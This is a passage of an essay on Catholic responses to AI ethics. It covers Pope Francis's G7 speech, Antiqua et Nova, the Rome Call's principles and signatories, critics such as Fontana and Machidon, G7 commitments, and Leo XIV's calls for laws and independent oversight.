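Francis's warning about education mostly holds, because it doesn't depend on his claim that AI can't produce anything new. He said that students make disproportionate use of AI for their papers, and that education could shrink to repeating notions instead of reflecting on them. A student who hands in a program's essay has skipped the reflection, however good the essay is, and a better program makes this more tempting. But the speech also suggests that teachers can object to the essay because AI has nothing new to offer, and that objection doesn't hold.

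The Vatican later improved on this part of the speech too. It accepts that AI can give students tailored support and immediate feedback, and distinguishes programs that help them think from those that only supply answers. It also warns that current programs sometimes invent information, which is a good reason for students to learn to check the output.

### Human and artificial intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova*

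By January 2025 the Vatican had dropped the claim that AI only repeats. *Antiqua et Nova* grants that AI can suggest solutions its programmers did not foresee, and can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often match or exceed people's. It instead distinguishes people from machines by the nature of human intelligence, which belongs to the whole person, grows through a body, emotions and relationships, and seeks what is true and good. Researchers, it says, judge a machine's intelligence only by its results. The document therefore describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

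This position is stronger than the one in the speech because no mathematical proof can refute it, but it is partly a matter of definition. The note says that AI can perform tasks but does not have "the ability to think". Someone who believes that thinking means doing certain things well will ask what is missing when a machine solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The Vatican answers that thinking, properly understood, is something a person does with his whole life. A reader who doesn't share its view of the person has little reason to accept that.

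The note is more cautious about morals. It says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open the possibility that it might one day. If people should decide only because they judge better, the case for human decisions could weaken as machines improve. Some evidence already weakens it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation of American bail decisions in which an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. But another study they review found that a widely used tool was harsher than judges and more often wrong.

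But the Vatican's note also argues that only a person can be a moral agent, because only a person acts freely and accepts the consequences. This argument doesn't depend on whether people or machines judge better. A prisoner who asks to go home can demand reasons from a judge, hope for mercy and hold somebody responsible if the answer is unjust. The Vatican also says that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability, and gives the example of someone who is unconscious. If that is right, people keep their worth even if machines outperform them.

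If the machine really were more accurate, insisting that a person decide would make some people suffer, in court as in war. The case for human decision is strongest where accuracy isn't the issue. A perfect forecast would remove the conflict between groups A and B because the tool would flag nobody wrongly, but somebody would still have to decide whether to keep a man in prison for a crime he had not yet committed.

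## Algorethics, the Rome Call and what was asked of politicians

The people who design a program settle some moral questions long before a judge or a prisoner encounters it. Francis turns to these questions after explaining how AI works. In the prepared text from the Holy See Press Office, he says that "no innovation is neutral", because every technology is also "an arrangement of power" that lets some people act and stops others. He adds that technology always carries its makers' worldview, more or less openly.

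Recommender systems, which pick the next video or post for a user, are an example. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, cites research on YouTube's system, which promoted conspiracy theories because it aimed to maximise the time people spent watching. The company chose that aim without viewers having any part in the decision, and nobody there had to believe the theories for the system to promote them.

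Francis says that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as results. People may rank values differently, so he proposes looking for "shared principles" that could help them settle dilemmas and conflicts.

Someone who puts public safety above privacy and someone who does the reverse will disagree about whether to install face-recognition cameras in a railway station. They could still agree that the police should announce the cameras, that a named official should answer for wrongful arrests, and that an innocent person should be able to get their record corrected. Agreement on these safeguards is worth having, but it doesn't settle whether to install the cameras.

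In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, similarly argued that developers should look for values that people broadly endorse, without waiting for agreement on moral truth. Machidon objects that cultures interpret even fairness differently. The dispute over COMPAS, the American risk tool, suggests that people within one country can too. ProPublica and the tool's developer both wanted impartial scores, but they measured impartiality differently, and no principle they both accepted could settle which measure to use. A shared principle can still rule out developers who never check for bias.

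### The Rome Call's six principles

Francis pointed to algorethics and the Rome Call for his shared principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Call on 28 February 2020. Its president, Archbishop Paglia, signed it with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice-president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. Italy was the only G7 government represented among these signatories.

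The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) defines algorethics as the ethical use of AI according to six principles. A company that signed it would still have to answer questions like those in the last column.

| Principle | What the 2020 text requires | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Explainable to whom, and in how much detail? |
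| Inclusion | Everyone should be able to benefit | Who pays for those who can't afford it? |
| Responsibility | Designers and deployers must act responsibly and transparently | Which of them answers for a particular harm? |
| Impartiality | Nobody should create bias or act on it | Which measure of fairness comes first? |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | How many errors are too many? |
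| Security and privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | What about people who aren't users, such as passers-by on camera? |

The wording on the Call's website is stricter in places. Rome Call's *The call* drops the words "in principle" and states that AI systems "must be understandable to all", a standard no large language model meets. Signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles, so it matters which wording they have in mind.

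### Who has signed

Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to promote reflection on the ethics of new technologies, and it now runs much of the work related to the Call. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call beside Paglia in January 2023, according to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, endorsed it in the spring of 2024 (Vatican News, 2024). In July, less than a month after the G7 summit, supporters met in Hiroshima. The Holy See's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories at the meeting.

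Companies have joined more slowly. Cisco signed in April 2024, according to the Holy See's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), and Qualcomm followed in June 2025. Salesforce signed that October, and the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier signatories. That list does not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models.

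In early December 2026, Salesforce was still the latest company to appear in the Rome Call website's news. The newer items are mostly about partnerships, including those with the University for Peace in March and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace in November. Civil-society groups and schools have also continued to sign. The Call has a respectable following, with unusually broad religious support, but few of these organisations build AI.

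### What a signature commits a company to

Rome Call's *Join Us* page sets out the conditions for an organisation to join. The organisation must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call to possible signatories, give it visibility and report on its own initiatives. It should also have no policies incompatible with the principles. In return, it joins a network and is listed on the website. The page sets no deadline for the reports, names no auditor and specifies no penalty for breaking a commitment.

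Signatories can also write their own promises, as the Canadian Council of Churches' *Rome Call for AI Ethics* shows. The general commitment "to request the development" of AI that serves every person makes sense for a church, but it is oddly weak for a technology company like Microsoft, which could develop such AI itself.

When the Call came out, Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would find it vague, impractical and unenforceable. It added that Microsoft and IBM already belonged to the Partnership on AI, which also had ethical principles and which some critics accused of helping to water down government regulation. A company can get good publicity from a Vatican ceremony and then carry on as before. Smith told The Wall Street Journal (*Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, 2020) that the signature affirmed Microsoft's commitment to develop AI "with a clear focus on ethical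 issues", but an outsider would have trouble proving that the company had broken such a promise.

Facial recognition offers a rough test of the Call's influence, because the Call singles it out as a technology with a higher risk to human rights. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it. Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. All three companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing much better than the Rome Call does.

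The Call's defenders can fairly reply that it was never meant to replace the law. The 2020 text says that legal regulations are "in some cases" indispensable, and it proposes considering a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision about them. Employees and journalists can also hold a company to a public promise. These are good answers to the charge that signatories wanted to avoid regulation, but they do not address the complaint that nobody checks whether signatories keep their promises.

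Francis's own premises make that complaint more serious. If technology arranges power, a voluntary code relies on the people who benefit to give up some of their power.

### Whether better design is enough

Machidon, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, develops this objection for recommender systems. He considers algorethics necessary but inadequate. Researchers already know several ways to improve such systems, such as showing users a wider range of views, adding some randomness, or letting people choose between methods of recommendation. He thinks platforms are unlikely to adopt such protections voluntarily, because their income depends on keeping people engaged. He cites internal TikTok documents in which compulsive use was "not a priority for any other team".

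He also points out that there is no standard way to evaluate whether a system is ethical. Without one, neither a company nor a regulator can show whether the company has kept its promise. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks", but Machidon complains that current rules mostly deal with transparency and risk assessment and do not require platforms to change how they pursue engagement. He wants laws that require this, along with more research and better education.

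Much of this is compatible with what Francis said. The Rome Call has a chapter on education, and Francis went straight from algorethics to politics in the speech. Machidon credits Francis with seeing that ethics must go beyond technology. Several of Machidon's remedies are also design changes, so in practice he partly wants the law to impose algorethics on companies that would not choose it. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks good engineers and a list of principles are enough, but Francis did not think that.

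### Two Catholic critics

In *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa* ("a missed opportunity"), Stefano Fontana (2024) made the more basic complaint that principles which depend on agreement have no firm foundation. He thought the speech contained too much technical detail and too little Catholic teaching, and wrote that a proposal to seek agreement would be good from a politician but was too little from a pope. He wanted to know what human dignity rests on and what makes politics "healthy". Benedict XVI had answered such questions in his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* by appealing to a natural moral law that God has written in the human heart.

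Fontana also claims that Francis never mentions God, but in the prepared text Francis calls human creativity God-given and speaks of people's openness to God. Fontana's deeper point still holds, because Francis doesn't explain in that text why dignity, or any of the shared principles, should bind somebody who rejects them. He only refers readers, in a footnote, to the Vatican's April 2024 declaration on human dignity.

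Francis was addressing Modi and Erdoğan as well as Macron, and an argument that began from Catholic doctrine would have lost many of his listeners. Fontana could reply that natural law is meant to be open to anyone who reasons, whatever their religion, but reasonable people also disagree about what natural law requires, so appealing to it would probably have replaced one dispute with another. Fontana is right that a consensus gives a government no reason to stay once it wants to leave, but a foundation would give it a reason only if it accepted that foundation.

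A commentator in Il Sussidiario complained that Francis never speaks of *coscienza*, which can mean conscience or consciousness, and so reduces AI to an ethical question about how to use a tool. The commentator means at least partly consciousness, since he goes on to ask whether AI could become conscious and what it means to be human.

This is only partly right about conscience. The word is missing from the prepared text, but when Francis mentions the call that people feel within themselves, he cites paragraph 16 of *Gaudium et Spes*, a Second Vatican Council document. That paragraph says that people find in their conscience a law written by God, in which their dignity consists. If Francis had quoted it instead of only citing it in brackets, he would have answered a good part of Fontana's complaint as well.

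The criticism is fair as a point about consciousness. Francis says that AI is not another human being, but he doesn't discuss whether it could have experiences. His successor, Leo XIV, denied that it does in his address of 30 October 2026, quoting his own encyclical, which says that AI systems have no body, do not live an experience and do not go through joy or pain.

The commentator was kinder about the speech as a whole. He thought Francis had said very important things about technology and could not have done more in the circumstances. He blamed the setting, because the G7 countries were no longer the most powerful in the world and speaking to them limited the pope's audience largely to the West. This is a particular problem for shared principles, because China was not at the summit.

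The Vatican has not settled the argument between Fontana's approach and the Rome Call's. In May 2026 the president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology told reporters that Leo would stress the need for a Christian vision of humanity, according to CNS's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*. Later that month Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor at the Academy for Life, said the Call was finding "very strong confirmation" in the current debate (Rome Call, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

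### The technocratic paradigm and "healthy politics"

Since *Laudato Si'* in 2015, Francis had warned of the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating everything as something to measure and control. He feared that AI would strengthen this habit and make cultures more uniform, and he thought the risk was inherent in AI's "fundamental design".

Recommender systems bear out the fear but only partly support the diagnosis. Machidon describes them as turning a person into a record of past behaviour and calculating what will hold that person's attention. But he also cites a project in which Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for leading people to them. Regret can also be counted by asking people about it, and much of the trouble came from what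 the company chose to measure.

Francis's argument is stronger if companies' choices cause much of the fault, because governments can then do something about it. If the fault were built into AI, it would be hard to see how AI could become a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm, as he hoped in a sentence that he did not read out.

He then quotes his encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, asking whether the world can function without politics, and answers no. He calls for a healthy politics that looks beyond immediate interests to the long-term common good, draws on many sectors and skills, and makes the economy serve a wider social programme. He warns that "piecemeal solutions or quick fixes" will not be enough.

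Francis told politicians what sort of people to be but said little about what they should do in practice. The only specific measure he proposed was a ban on autonomous weapons, and he left out his earlier call for a treaty on AI. Popes often leave the details of legislation to legislators, with good reason, but this can't fully explain the omission, because he had asked for the treaty only six months before.

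The ordinary turnover of leaders in democracies was also an obstacle to the appeal for long-term thinking. Of the seven national leaders who represented the G7 in Apulia, only Macron and Meloni were still in office by the next summit, in June 2025.

### What the G7 promised on AI

The G7 leaders thanked Francis in the Apulia communiqué's general chapter on AI, which contains more definite promises than his speech. They supported a reporting framework for companies to describe how they apply the Hiroshima AI Process's code of conduct. They also asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work.

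The labour ministers adopted the promised plan in September 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, opened the promised reporting framework to companies in February 2025.

There is no good evidence that Francis influenced either measure. The G7 had already promised tools for monitoring the code when it published the code in October 2023, before Francis was invited. The Rome Call's signatories shared the concern for workers, having opposed AI whose only goal was profit or the gradual replacement of people at work, but governments already knew that voters worry about their jobs.

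The reporting framework improves on the Rome Call by having companies publicly answer a common set of questions, so readers can compare them. But it is still voluntary, and the companies still report on themselves.

At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity". They still wanted a human-centric approach, but they focused mainly on helping governments and small businesses adopt AI. This did not contradict Francis, who had also spoken of AI's benefits, including easier access to knowledge and relief from arduous work, but it largely left out his worries about power.

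### What Leo XIV asks of governments

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) asks for more legal and institutional controls than Francis did at the summit. He calls for strong laws, supervision by independent bodies, users who understand the technology, and politicians who do not shirk their duty. He repeated these demands in an address to a network of Catholic legislators on 21 August (Holy See, 2026). He told them that good laws should encourage scientific creativity while protecting users from exploitation, preserving their privacy and making the use of new technologies transparent.

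Leo also wanted oversight at local, national and international levels, so that no single ideology or interest determines the values in AI systems. This takes up Francis's point about the worldview of a technology's makers. Francis hoped the makers would accept shared principles, whereas Leo wanted other people to be able to examine the values the makers had built in.

Foreign-policy specialists took an interest in the encyclical. The panel for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026), on 30 July, included a fellow in nuclear security and experts in technology ethics and bioethics. Craig Douglas Albert gave the sharpest response from a policy scholar, but his objections concerned war, not Leo's proposals for civilian regulation.

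In his October address, Leo XIV opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personality. He feared that this would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested considering a legal status for the most advanced robots, so that they could be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Leo's worry seems more practical, because a robot can pay only with money that somebody has given it, and a developer might give it very little.

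He also said that people could refuse some uses of AI altogether, and that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge. To provide that access, governments would have to spend money as well as write rules.

His most useful addition was to say that many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing. He asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. Such institutions would need access to companies' systems and the power to order companies to correct problems, and governments would have to grant them both.
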